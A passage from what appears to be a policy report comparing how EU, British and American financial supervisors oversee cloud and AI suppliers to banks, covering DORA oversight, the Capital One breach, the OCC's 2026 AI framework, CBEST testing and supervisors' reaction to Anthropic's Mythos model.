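Recommendations can cover security measures such as software patches and encryption, the supplier's terms for financial firms, and its use of subcontractors. Suppose a cloud company supplies the model behind the loan assistant and replaces that model for all its customers at once. The overseer could probably recommend that the company keep the old version running until banks have tested the new one. If the company refused and gave a reasonable explanation, the overseer could do little more by itself.

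Several of the most important suppliers are American, which also makes oversight harder. The Act partly addresses this by barring financial firms from using a designated supplier from outside the EU unless the supplier sets up an EU subsidiary within 12 months of designation. For the first list, that deadline passed in November 2026. Regulators can still inspect sites outside the EU only if the supplier consents and the host country's authorities do not object. Bank risk managers doubted how far EU regulators could impose their will on foreign technology companies, according to *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*.

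This would matter even more for an AI developer than for a cloud company. A cloud company has data centres in Europe that inspectors can enter, whereas a developer's test results, training records and most knowledgeable engineers may all be in California. The overseer could demand documents through the developer's European subsidiary but would struggle to check whether they were complete.

### Telling banks to stop using a service

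If a supplier does not fix a serious problem, the remaining power lies with its customers' supervisors. These are the European Central Bank (ECB) for the largest euro-area banks and a national supervisor for most other firms.

These supervisors tell firms about the risks that the lead overseer has identified. Each firm must then take these into account when managing the supplier. If a supervisor thinks a firm has not done enough, it warns the firm that it may order a suspension within 60 days. As a last resort, it can require the firm to suspend some or all of its use of the service until the supplier has dealt with the risks, or even to end the contract.

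After an inspection, the lead overseer has up to three months to issue recommendations, the supplier has 60 days to reply, and the warning period for the bank is another 60 days. These steps can take about seven months in total, not counting the time the supervisor needs to judge the bank's response. The supervisor must also give the bank enough time to adjust its contracts and move to an alternative, and consider whether suspension would disrupt the bank's work.

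Supervisors could not lightly make a bank suspend its use of a cloud company that runs its payments. Suspending an AI service would be more practical, because the suspension can be partial. A supervisor could tell a bank to stop using a cloud company's AI model for loan decisions but let it keep its data and payment systems with that company. Loan officers would have more work, but customers could still access their money.

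National supervisors may also respond inconsistently when a supplier rejects a recommendation. The lead overseer can then send them an opinion, but it is confidential and does not bind them. DLA Piper (2025) found that penalties for financial firms that break the Act also differ considerably between countries. A supplier could therefore lose its customers in one country and keep them in another, even though its service has the same weakness in both.

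### What the registers show and what they miss

An examiner at a single bank might find a well-managed contract with a small software vendor and see no reason to worry. The registers could show that dozens of other banks use the same vendor for payments, which no bank would have known or had much reason to find out. They let supervisors identify such a vendor before it fails. This is useful because third-party failures caused nearly a third of the 3,383 major technology incidents that financial firms reported in 2025, according to A&O Shearman's *ESAs 2025 report on major ICT-related incidents*.

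The registers are less informative about AI. In the loan example, the bank would certainly list its software vendor, but supervisors could see the developer only if the vendor had identified it to the bank and the bank had recorded it. Liber (2026), in *Securing NIS2, DORA compliance in the cloud supply chain*, writes that customers of online software services often have limited visibility into their providers' security and dependencies.

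The Act recognises the problem and requires firms to assess whether long chains of subcontractors would make it harder to monitor a critical function. Contracts must also state whether such functions may be subcontracted. But a bank can record only what it knows, and a clause allowing subcontracting does not identify which model the vendor is using at any given time.

Some AI would not appear as a supplier relationship. A bank can download a model with freely available weights and run it on its own servers without signing a service contract with the developer. If fifty banks did this with the same model, they would share its faults, but their registers might list fifty different hosting arrangements. Outages may be less of a concern in this case, since the banks would not depend on one company to keep the model running, but the model's wrong answers could still affect all of them.

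Timing also limits the oversight, because national supervisors pass on the register data once a year and a vendor could change its model several times between submissions.

The lead overseer can fill some of these gaps by asking the suppliers. It could, for example, ask Microsoft which AI models it provides to European banks and how many banks use each one. The Act probably permits this request, since it entitles the overseer to any information it needs for its oversight. The answer would not cover models that banks obtain in other ways.

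Supervisors can also use contracts to reach a developer that is not on the list. If a developer sells directly to a bank for a critical or important function, the contract must allow the bank and its supervisor to inspect and audit the developer. The developer must also notify the bank of developments that could materially affect the service. These rights are substantial, but a supervisor would have to use them bank by bank, and a bank's contract with a software vendor would not automatically bind the developer that supplies the vendor.

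### The first year of examinations

The European Supervisory Authorities' *Programma di lavoro ESAs 2026* (2025) scheduled the first full cycle of oversight for 2026, including the first examinations. The joint teams were in place by the end of 2025. As of early December 2026, the authorities do not appear to have published any findings.

Outsiders cannot yet tell whether the examinations have made any supplier safer, and the lack of published findings is weak evidence either way. The Act requires public disclosure only when a supplier fails to answer a recommendation or gives an inadequate explanation, or when the overseer imposes a penalty. Examiners may have found serious faults that the suppliers agreed to correct, or found little, or they may still be at work.

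The European Supervisory Authorities disclosed in *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (31 July 2026) that they had asked relevant critical suppliers how they were handling the risks and opportunities of frontier AI. They used the answers to set priorities for 2027. They had also begun adding AI-related risks to their examination method, and expected the 2027 examinations to cover them.

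The statement is mainly about attackers using AI to find and exploit weaknesses in software. Examiners in 2027 could therefore conclude that a cloud company is well protected against AI-assisted attacks without considering whether the AI models it sells to banks are reliable.

The statement imposes no new legal duties on AI developers, as Goodwin's *Frontier AI and DORA* (2026) points out, but the law firm expects financial customers to ask developers more detailed questions, including about how they govern model development and how their models fail. Banks may learn more as a result, particularly large banks whose business a developer wants to keep. A small bank that buys an AI product from a vendor has much less bargaining power.

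The Act makes suppliers pay the full cost of their oversight, and the authorities prepared to collect the fees from 2026. Linklaters' *Commission finalises approach to criticality criteria and oversight fees* reported that the European Commission initially planned to split the costs equally among the first group of suppliers. The Act's general principle, however, is that fees should be proportionate to turnover, and a supplier much smaller than Amazon could reasonably object to paying the same amount.

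Cloud suppliers may also face overlapping rules, because they fall under a separate EU cybersecurity law, NIS2. DORA requires the lead overseer to take account of NIS2 and, where necessary, to consult the authorities responsible for it. On 19 November 2025, the day after the list appeared, the Commission proposed amendments to DORA as part of a wider package on digital rules. Osborne Clarke (2025) shows these amendments marked up in the text. In January 2026, the European authorities also agreed to cooperate with the British regulators on overseeing critical suppliers, which could spare companies on both lists some duplicate questions.

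### How the EU regime does on the six tests

The regime gives the authorities good legal reach over the companies on its list, at least inside the EU. The Act also allows the authorities to add an AI developer, but they have not done so. Until they do, they can reach most developers only through contracts or cloud companies.

It is too early to judge the teams' expertise. Members must know about technology and operational risk, but the Act does not require any of them to understand AI models. The authorities can bring in independent experts at the suppliers' expense, which should help if the authorities begin to examine AI developers. Without published findings, outsiders cannot check whether the teams have noticed faults that the suppliers missed.

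The regime's main strength is the information it gives the authorities. They receive registers of technology contracts from across European finance and can demand more information from the designated suppliers. The registers give them a better view of the whole system than any single bank could have, although they omit hidden AI models and cover only the financial sector.

The oversight system is weakest in its power to act. The lead overseer can fine a supplier for withholding evidence of a fault but cannot order it to repair the fault. Bank supervisors have real power to restrict use of the service, but they must impose the restriction on the banks, and they may not all agree to do so.

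The authorities published their list quickly, ten months after the Act began to apply, but this was almost three years after the EU adopted the law in December 2022. They expect to start examining AI-related threats in 2027, and a serious disagreement with a supplier could then take most of another year to reach suspension.

The EU's lead overseer can fine a designated supplier for failing to provide information but can only recommend that it fix problems, while British regulators can give binding directions but cannot impose fines. The EU's supervisors choose which suppliers to designate, whereas in Britain the Treasury makes the final decision. The EU started with 19 suppliers and Britain with four, and both took about three years after passing the law to designate them. If an AI developer came under both regimes, the European authorities would probably be better at finding out which financial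 firms depended on it, and the British regulators would be better placed to make it fix a problem.

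## American bank examiners, from technology vendors to AI

American bank regulators can examine a technology supplier without designating it first. Under the Bank Service Company Act of 1962, they may examine the work that an outside firm does for a bank as if the bank were doing it on its own premises. Congress passed the Act when banks were starting to send their bookkeeping to outside computer centres. It covers tasks such as sorting cheques and posting interest, along with other "clerical, bookkeeping, accounting, statistical, or similar functions". Regulators have read that phrase broadly enough to include cloud computing.

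The OCC, the FDIC and the Federal Reserve usually examine the largest vendors together. They rate each vendor, and its client banks can see the main part of the report. A bank must tell its regulator about a new service contract within 30 days.

The National Credit Union Administration, which supervises credit unions, does not have this power. Congress gave it a temporary version in 1998, to prepare for the year 2000 computer problem, and let it expire at the end of 2001. If a vendor sold the loan assistant to both banks and credit unions, the banks' examiners could demand to see its records, while the credit unions' examiners could only request them.

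It is harder for the agencies to punish a vendor than to examine one. They can generally penalise an outside contractor only if it knowingly or recklessly took part in a violation or an unsafe practice that harmed a bank or was likely to. They have occasionally taken action, as in 2011, when they issued an order against Lender Processing Services, which prepared foreclosure papers for mortgage companies. Its staff had signed sworn statements without checking them. The company's successor paid $65 million in 2017.

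### The Capital One breach

Capital One, a large credit card lender, began moving its computing to Amazon Web Services in about 2015. In March 2019 Paige Thompson, a former Amazon engineer, found a mistake in how the bank had set up a firewall, the filter between its web applications and the internet. She used it to send a request through the firewall to an internal Amazon service that issues temporary credentials to a customer's machines. Capital One had given the firewall much more access than it needed, so these credentials gave her access to the bank's stored files.

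Thompson copied data on about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada, mostly from credit card applications. The files included about 140,000 US Social Security numbers. Capital One learned of the theft only in July, when an outsider emailed the bank.

The Wall Street Journal reported that examiners from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond visited an Amazon site in Virginia in April 2019, and that Amazon let them read certain documents on its laptops but not take anything away. The theft had already happened, but neither company knew about it yet. A visit like this would have been unlikely to reveal it, because the mistake was in Capital One's own settings.

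In August 2020 the OCC fined Capital One $80 million. It found that the bank had not properly assessed the risks before moving to the cloud and that its internal auditors had missed numerous weaknesses. When the auditors did raise concerns, the board had not held managers to account. The Federal Reserve ordered the parent company to improve its risk management but did not fine it. Capital One later agreed to pay $190 million to settle a lawsuit by customers, who had also sued Amazon.

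Bank regulators announced no action against Amazon, which said the customer's configuration was at fault, not the cloud itself. Senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate whether Amazon should have protected customers against a well-known type of attack. The commission announced no action either. In November 2019 Amazon introduced a version of its credential service that is harder to exploit with this type of attack, but left the old version available.

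Fining Capital One was reasonable, because it chose the firewall settings and could have chosen better ones. But Amazon's design made the mistake more dangerous, and Amazon could reduce the danger for thousands of customers with one change. The OCC's fine gave other banks a strong reason to check their settings, but gave Amazon little reason to change its product. With the loan assistant, the cause would be harder to identify. A bank can read its firewall settings, but it may never learn whether the wrong terms came from its vendor's instructions or from the model.

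The case is also some evidence of how well examiners check a bank's own risk management process. The weaknesses dated from about 2015, but the OCC did not act publicly until five years later, after a thief had found them. Examiners may have warned the bank privately earlier, but any such warnings did not prevent the theft.

### What the Treasury learned about the cloud

The US Treasury published *The Financial Services Sector's Adoption of Cloud Services* in February 2023, after interviewing banks, regulators and cloud companies. The report neither encouraged nor discouraged banks' use of the cloud. Three of the problems it described apply almost directly to AI models.

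One was bargaining power. A few companies dominated the market, and small banks in particular often had to accept standard contracts. This weakens an approach that relies on banks to obtain audit rights and notice of changes from their suppliers.

Banks also struggled to find people who could set up cloud services securely. The cloud companies offered many security tools, but banks needed skilled staff to use them properly, as Capital One had found out.

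Banks told the Treasury that cloud companies did not give them enough information about outages and other risks to judge how safe a service was. The authorities also lacked consistent data on how much of the financial system depended on each company.

In response, the Treasury set up a steering group of officials and worked with the industry on shared terms, better information and joint exercises. It did not ask Congress for a British-style power to designate cloud companies. When generative AI arrived, American regulators therefore had only their existing powers, which were considerable, and these three problems were only partly solved.

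### Guidance that leaves out the newest AI

In April 2026 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk management. The new version, which the OCC issued as Bulletin 2026-13, is less prescriptive. According to RiskTemplate (2026), a seller of compliance documents, it no longer calls for banks to review their model policies every year and is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

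Orrick notes that the guidance also explicitly excludes generative AI, which produces text, images or software code, and agentic AI (AI agents). The guidance covers a bank's conventional credit-scoring model but not the loan assistant, although both influence who gets a loan.

A technical argument for the exclusion is that rules written for credit scores do not deal well with AI agents. According to *SR 26-2 lands*, an article by Roval AI, which sells AI governance products, the guidance defines a model as a method that turns data into "quantitative estimates". Banks can check an estimate against what later happened. But an agent takes actions, so a bank needs to know whether the agent had permission to act, whether anyone can reverse the action and how much damage it could do.

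This is a better reason to write different guidance than to have none. Stanley (2026) writes in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that regulators have signalled that AI is improving too fast for definitive guidance to be practical, but argues that banks still have to face the risks. A commentary in American Banker asks whether a bank could name the person accountable for each of its AI agents "without making a phone call first".

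The excluded systems are still subject to other rules, including consumer and lending law. Tyche Consulting points out that the agencies' 2023 guidance on third-party risk still covers models that banks rent from vendors. The remaining gap is therefore mainly a lack of advice on how to test and monitor a kind of system that banks already use.

### What examiners began to ask

Without waiting for new guidance, the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking detailed questions about AI during routine examinations in June 2026, according to a Reuters report summarised in PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). Examiners asked whether a system could reach or infer data it was not supposed to have, whether the bank could shut it down, and whether vendors and their subcontractors met the same standards as the bank.

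The question about subcontractors could help an examiner find the developer behind the loan assistant. A bank that didn't know which model its vendor used would at least have to find out. However, Reuters reported that the questions were meant only to deepen regulators' understanding, and a bank with poor answers would not necessarily have to improve anything.

By October three US regulators, including the Federal Reserve, had widened their questions. Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) report in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that the regulators asked whether banks used Chinese AI, whether they used agents to defend against cyber attacks, and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. Both accounts, which rely on unnamed sources, suggest that examiners can change their questions within months and without a new law.

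State regulators went further in September, when their umbrella group, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), issued a playbook with questions, documents to request and risk tiers that examiners may use, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, mostly smaller ones that also have a federal supervisor. A small bank may have no AI specialist, and its examiner may not have one either, so a common list of questions should help both.

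### The OCC's framework

On 4 November 2026 the OCC issued Bulletin 2026-54, a guide for its examiners on how banks use AI. It is titled *Super Intelligence* (2026) because US agencies now use that term for AI under Executive Order 14434. The guide covers everyday uses such as credit decisions, payments and customer service, and is not limited to unusually capable systems. It is mostly about generative and agentic AI, which the April guidance left out.

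The framework has sixteen components, which the OCC groups into six pillars. The table applies each pillar to a hypothetical agent that pays a bank's own suppliers.

| Pillar | What the examiner considers | Example for the payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Which actions the bank permits | It may pay approved invoices but not change a supplier's bank details |
| Risk | What happens if the system gets something wrong | Money reaches a fraudster and the bank cannot get it back |
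| Control | What stops unauthorised or unsafe actions | An employee must approve any payment above a set amount |
| Oversight | Who watches the system and who answers for it | A named executive receives reports of wrong payments |
| Resilience | Whether the bank can contain a failure and keep working | Staff can switch the agent off and pay invoices themselves |
| Assurance | What evidence there is that the controls still work | The bank repeats its tests when the model changes |

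#### Grading a payment agent

The framework also includes an illustrative method for sorting uses into risk tiers. The tier should depend on what could go wrong, how much authority the bank has given the system and how closely people monitor it, not on how advanced the technology is. For example, the OCC says a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts.

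Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists the factors a bank may consider. Suppose the payment agent can send up to $1 million at a time through an instant payment system without human approval. The financial consequences are large, and the payment is practically irreversible. The agent is highly autonomous and has broad permissions. It also depends on other systems, such as the supplier database, so an attacker who changed an account number there could get the agent to send money to the wrong account. If the bank rents the model, the bank may know little about the model's origins or when it will change.

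This agent belongs in or near the highest tier on nearly every factor. The bank could lower its tier without changing the model by having the agent only prepare payments and an employee release them. The OCC calls this a human in the loop, meaning someone approves an action before it happens. With a human on the loop, the agent acts by itself while someone monitors it and can step in. This is a weaker safeguard for instant payments because the money may be gone before anyone reacts.

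The loan assistant would be harder to grade. A loan officer reviews its recommendations, which lowers the risk of that function, but nobody reviews its answers before applicants read them. An examiner who graded the whole product by the loan officer's involvement would miss the function that quoted the wrong terms. Grading each function separately would take longer but be more accurate.

#### Vendors

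The OCC puts vendor risk under assurance, alongside testing, documentation and internal audit. This is sensible, since a bank that rents a model needs evidence from somebody else that the model works. The framework also says that banks may have to adapt how and how often they validate a system that relies on a supplier's continuously changing model. It suggests elsewhere that a bank revisit its privacy controls when it changes provider, and that internal reports cover concentrations.

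PYMNTS's *What Banks Can Do to Prepare for OCC Scrutiny of AI* (2026) reports that Alexander Boyd of the law firm Polsinelli urged banks to review vendor contracts and incident plans, especially where AI agents can change account records or execute transactions. He also suggested writing down what each tool may do, which customer data it can reach and who can shut it down.

The developer may still refuse to share the test results the bank needs. The framework helps the examiner ask the bank better questions, but it does not give the bank more bargaining power. The OCC would have to use the 1962 Act to question the vendor directly.

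#### Why banks do not have to follow it

The OCC states that the framework sets no supervisory expectations or enforceable standards. Banks are not expected to use it to assess themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). The OCC's wording is consistently permissive. For example, banks "may" document an agent's limits, and controls "could" become stricter as the possible consequences grow. Examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk, and banks do not have to set a separate limit on the AI risk they will accept.

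If an examiner discovers that the bank has never tested the payment agent's off switch, the examiner can ask why but cannot formally criticise the bank just for departing from the framework. The joint rule took effect two days before the framework appeared, so without a violation of the law, the examiner would have to point to material financial harm. An untested switch on an agent that can send $1 million at a time might qualify at a small bank, but probably not at a very large one unless the agent could send many such payments before anyone noticed.

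The examiner might find it easier to act on the loan assistant, although it moves no money. If it quoted wrong terms to applicants, the bank may have broken consumer protection law, and the examiner would not need to show that the bank's finances were in danger. The examiner's formal powers are therefore fairly strong once a fault has harmed customers, but weaker while it is only a risk.

The framework is still likely to have some effect, because banks want to know what examiners will ask and to have answers ready. The OCC also plans to update it regularly, which is much easier with a guide than with a regulation. The OCC used AI to help prepare the text and notes that a human reviewed and approved it.

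### The dispute over limits on examiners

Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, wants oversight to depend on how much is at stake. In May 2026 she called for adaptable guidance and for regulators to support banks in adopting AI safely (ABA Banking Journal, *Bowman*, 2026). In a July speech she argued for lighter oversight of low-risk uses (Campbell, *Bowman*, 2026). In September she said that boards and managers should actively work to prevent cyber incidents, but that oversight should reflect a bank's size and complexity (also reported by Campbell).

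Examiners have good reason to spend less time on low-risk uses of AI, since a week spent on a tool that summarises meetings is a week not spent on an agent that sends payments. But it is hard to know which uses are low-risk, because the bank makes the first assessment and may not understand the model it rents. Several low-risk uses could also share one model and fail at the same time.

The more serious disagreement is about the rule on formal criticism. The OCC (2026) says the rule makes examiners put material financial risks ahead of concerns about policies, process and documentation. According to Morgan Lewis (2026), standards had also varied between agencies and were often unpublished. A bank could therefore reasonably complain that it did not know what examiners would criticize.

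The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 gives supporters of the rule a decent argument. The Federal Reserve's review found that the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it collapsed, so supporters can say that examiners raised too many issues and didn't press hard enough on the few that mattered. But the review also found that supervisors were too slow to force the bank to fix known problems, and a higher bar for criticism does not make them act faster.

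Warren, now the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, thinks the rule will stop examiners from dealing with AI-assisted cyber attacks. In a letter to the Treasury secretary dated 3 June 2026, which the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published, she objected to the proposed definition of an unsafe or unsound practice, the legal basis for many of the agencies' harsher penalties. A practice would have to be "likely" to cause material financial harm, and possible or plausible harm would not be enough. She pointed out that it is hard to estimate how likely an attacker is to use a weakness that has been found but not yet exploited.

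The final rule kept the word "likely" in that definition, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026). The test for a matter requiring attention is slightly easier to meet, since the examiner need only show that harm could reasonably be expected. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that in October Warren asked the regulators to scrap the new limits, again citing AI.

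Capital One is a useful test of her argument. The fine and the customer settlement came to $270 million, about 5% of the company's 2019 profit of roughly $5.5 billion. The theft of data on more than 100 million people had other costs too, but it did not come close to threatening the bank's survival. An examiner who had found the firewall mistake in 2018 might therefore have struggled to show that it could materially harm the bank's finances. The examiner could perhaps have relied instead on the federal information security standards that the OCC cited when it fined the bank. No comparable technical standards exist for generative AI.

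Warren also objects to having fewer examiners. Bowman announced in October 2025 that the Federal Reserve would cut its supervision and regulation staff by 30%, and Banking Dive quotes her as seeking "a flatter organizational structure and fewer management layers". If most of the cuts fell on managers, they might barely reduce the time examiners spend with banks. A later letter to Bowman, also published by the Senate Banking Committee, cites a Wall Street Journal report that supervisors had sidelined some examiners after banks complained about them. If other examiners concluded that being tough on banks would hurt their careers, this could affect supervision more than the wording of any rule.

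State attorneys general have taken the dispute to Congress. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, contrasts their position with that of the federal agencies, which had excluded agentic AI from their guidance throughout the year. The OCC has since given examiners a framework they can use, but it does not meet the demand for binding rules.

Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, takes a position between the two. In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026), he argues that examiners already have tools to make sure these systems operate safely. He is probably right about what examiners can inspect, but the new rule restricts how they can act on their findings.

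Some banks want clearer rules. The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group, says nobody has fully settled who is responsible when an AI agent sends money to the wrong place. It points to the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, which set out who bears the loss when an electronic payment goes wrong and, in the association's view, helped such payments spread. Examiners cannot settle this question bank by bank, however good the framework is.

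### American supervision on the six tests

American bank regulators have wide legal reach on paper. They can examine a software vendor far too small for Britain or the EU to designate. They could also argue that a developer whose model drafts loan recommendations performs a clerical or statistical service for a bank, even if the bank's contract is with a software vendor instead. No agency has publicly reported examining an AI developer on this basis, and a developer might well challenge that argument. Even if the argument succeeded, the Act would cover only the service to the bank, not how the developer trains its models or uses them internally.

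Regulators acknowledge that expertise is a weakness. An Independent Banker article on AI guides for community banks quotes one expert as saying that people in supervision "are still learning about this technology" and need to share a vocabulary with the banks. CSBS has set up an advisory group with members from universities, industry and nonprofits. Outside advice should help examiners ask better questions, but agencies still need staff who can tell when a bank's answer is wrong.

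Regulators can get plenty of information from a bank, as the questions in June and October suggest, but they learn much less about the developer. The 30-day notice covers the bank's contract with its vendor but does not have to identify the model.

One examination of a shared vendor can help every bank that uses it. In a 2025 paper that Warren quotes, Federal Reserve economists studied large institutions' dependence on the same cloud and cybersecurity companies. But the OCC's framework does not require a bank to add up its AI risks, let alone compare them with those of other banks, so an examiner who followed it closely could still miss that several banks use the same model.

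Of the three systems, the American one has the longest record of enforcement. The OCC fined Capital One, and the agencies have penalised a vendor, which neither the British nor the European regime for critical suppliers has yet done. Both penalties came after the damage had occurred. Under the 2026 rule, many examiners who find an AI fault that has not yet caused harm can only make an observation.

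How quickly the regulators act depends on what they are trying to do. They changed their examination questions within months and produced the framework about seven months after leaving the same technology out of their guidance, but the Capital One fine came just over a year after the bank disclosed the breach.

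## Cyber tests, incident reports and the frontier models of 2026

Since 2014, British regulators have arranged for hired hackers to attack large banks, so the banks can fix weaknesses before criminals find them. Supervisors in other countries run similar tests, and many have added crisis exercises and tight deadlines for reporting incidents. This work is the best evidence that financial supervisors can handle a technology from outside their field. In April 2026 Anthropic, an American AI developer, announced a model that had found thousands of serious software flaws, and supervisors had to work out quickly what the model meant for banks.

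### A supervised attack on a live bank

The British exercise is called CBEST. Regulators usually choose which firms take part and sometimes request a test after an incident, but a firm can also volunteer. A test takes 9 to 12 months on average, according to the Bank of England's guide for participants, *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*.

The bank first sets up a small control group of senior people. Nobody else at the bank may know about the test, so that the security staff react as they would to a real attack. The group agrees with the regulators which services to target, such as payments, and hires two accredited outside companies. All this takes about six weeks.

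A threat intelligence company then spends about ten weeks studying who might attack the bank and what an attacker could learn about it. It writes realistic scenarios, such as a break-in through a supplier or with the help of a disloyal employee. A penetration testing company then tries to carry out those scenarios on the bank's live systems. This phase, including planning and review, takes about 14 weeks, and the control group can halt the test if it threatens a real service. In the last four weeks or so, the bank settles a plan for repairs, which the regulators supervise.

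The regulators lead the exercise, but private companies do the hacking and most of the other technical work. The regulators' own cyber specialists and supervisors read the reports, form a view of the bank's security and press the bank to act on the results. The regulators also check that the bank has signed up for warnings about network threats from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ.

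The European version, TIBER-EU, follows much the same steps. The ECB published it in 2018 and left adoption to national authorities. Since January 2025, DORA has required financial firms selected by the authorities to take such a test, normally every three years. The attack phase must last at least 12 weeks, and banks that the ECB supervises directly must always use outside testers. An authority certifies each test so that other EU countries can accept the result instead of testing the same firm again.

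### What the attackers found

In January 2026 the British regulators published lessons from recent tests (A&O Shearman, *UK regulators publish joint 2025 CBEST thematic report*, 2026). The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* covers 13 tests, in which the attackers used 469 successful tactics, about 36 per test.

Many of the weaknesses were ordinary. Some firms had not installed security updates. Staff kept passwords in spreadsheets, and helpdesks assisted people without properly checking who they were. Monitoring at several firms was slow to detect intruders.

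The Bank of England's *2023 CBEST thematic* and the 2024 guide for participants also stressed basic cyber hygiene. This repetition suggests that publishing lessons from one group of firms has not been enough to make others fix the same faults. It does not prove that banks ignore their own results, because the regulators may test different firms each year. The 2025 findings come with no new requirements, so a firm that was not in the test can read them without acting on them.

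The firms also graded their own use of threat intelligence, and on average they beat their targets in every area. Those grades alone would have given a supervisor little reason to worry. The attack gives supervisors evidence that does not depend on the bank's self-assessment, and they rarely have such evidence when they ask a bank about its AI.

### Rehearsing a crisis

CBEST examines one firm at a time. The Bank of England's 2024 cyber stress test instead examined how the financial system would be affected if an attack corrupted data used in settlement, when money and securities change hands. Banks and some of their customers, including insurers and building societies, worked through three versions of the scenario: a suspected attack, a confirmed attack and a longer one. *Thematic findings from the 2024 Cyber Stress Test* (Mackinnon and Benjamin, 2025) reported the results to the industry.

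Some participants said they would stop processing transactions altogether, partly because they thought FCA rules on treating customers fairly prevented them from putting urgent payments first. The FCA answered that rigidly processing payments in the order they arrived was more likely to break those rules. This misunderstanding could have made a real crisis worse, and a bank could not have confidently resolved it alone.

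The test also exposed a conflict between safety and speed. A firm under attack may disconnect from shared systems to stop the attack spreading, but then it cannot make payments through them. Participants acknowledged that it might take them too long to get outside assurance that reconnecting was safe. Most did not fully understand the FPC's standard that firms should be able to complete payments by the end of the day they are due.

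Firms took part voluntarily, modelling their responses and discussing them in workshops. The exercise was a good way to find bad assumptions, but it could not show whether a bank's backups would work.

The ECB ran a larger exercise in the same year. It asked 109 banks to imagine that all their preventive measures had failed and an attack had damaged the databases of their core systems, according to Finextra's *ECB cyber security test reveals room for improvement*. The ECB examined 28 of the banks in more depth. The ECB (2024) found that banks had response and recovery plans but needed to improve them, and it used the findings in its annual review of each bank.

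### The duty to report incidents

Supervisors also need to hear about real attacks. American bank regulators adopted a rule in November 2021 that requires banks to report serious computer-security incidents within 36 hours of identifying them, and the EU has had common reporting deadlines for financial firms under DORA since January 2025.

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| First report | Within 36 hours of the bank determining that a serious incident has occurred | Within 4 hours of the bank classifying an incident as major, and normally within 24 hours of noticing it |
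| Later reports | None under this rule | An intermediate report within 72 hours of the first, then a final report within a month |
| The supplier's duty | Tell affected banks as soon as possible if it expects a serious disruption of four hours or more | Help the bank deal with the incident, as the contract must require |

In both systems, the deadline depends partly on when the bank decides that an incident is serious enough to report. An American bank that takes three days to decide may report on the fifth day. A European bank that realises late that an incident is major has four hours from that point. The simplicity of the American rule makes up for this, since a phone call or an email is enough. McCaul (2024), in slides for the ECB, described incident reporting as a way to monitor cyber threats in real time.

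These rules apply once something has gone wrong at a bank or its supplier. A developer that discovers its new model can break into widely used software has not had an incident of this kind, so the rules do not require it to tell a bank supervisor. The rules probably would not cover the loan assistant's wrong terms either.

### How supervisors learned about Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found flaws in every major operating system and web browser, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic did not release the model to the public, but gave access to a group of partners that included Amazon, Google, Microsoft and one bank, JPMorganChase, so that they could repair their software before other developers had similar models. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations,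 which it did not name.

Many of the partners had already been using the model for several weeks, so JPMorganChase may have known more about it in March than its examiners did. Anthropic had also been talking to US officials, although its announcement does not name their agencies. Fortune (2026) cited a report by the news site Axios that Anthropic had privately warned top officials about large-scale cyber attacks.

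On the day of the announcement, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called bank chiefs to a meeting in Washington. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) listed the heads of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs among those summoned. JPMorgan's Jamie Dimon could not attend. White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett confirmed that Bessent and Powell had discussed the cyber risks with the bankers, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026).

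The officials responded very quickly, partly because many of the executives were already in town. However, they summoned only banks that regulators consider important to the whole financial system. Thousands of smaller American banks run the same operating systems and browsers, and usually have fewer people to fix them.

Elsewhere, the Bank of Canada met Canadian banks on Friday 10 April, after the announcement. By Sunday the Bank of England, the FCA and the British Treasury were in talks with the NCSC, according to a Financial Times story relayed by Reuters (2026). The Bank of England then put Mythos on the agenda of the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Set to Discuss Anthropic’s Mythos With Banks* (2026). The Next Web's *UK banks get their Mythos briefing within days* lists the heads of Britain's eight largest banks among the group's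 members, along with the regulators and the NCSC.

On 15 April the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, warned in New York that Mythos could "crack the whole cyber risk world open", as quoted by The Next Web (2026). Bailey also chairs the FSB, whose members include central banks and finance ministries from the largest economies, and he asked Anthropic to brief them. KSL's *Anthropic to brief global watchdog on cyber flaws exposed by Mythos* reported on 18 May, almost six weeks after the announcement, that the company was preparing to do so. The briefing depended on Bailey's request and Anthropic's agreement.

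### Who could use the model

Neither of Anthropic's main announcements about the programme names a financial supervisor among the organisations with access. Shopifreaks' newsletter item *Anthropic will give UK banks access to its Mythos cybersecurity model* (2026) relayed an interview in which the company's regional head said British banks would get controlled access within a week. If that happened, the banks could try the model on their own software while their supervisors still depended on other people's accounts of it.

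A supervisor may not need access to the model. The Bank of England does not carry out CBEST attacks itself, and it could learn a good deal from government specialists and from banks that used Mythos. But if a bank reported that the model had found nothing serious, a supervisor with no independent test would struggle to tell whether the bank was secure or had looked in the wrong places.

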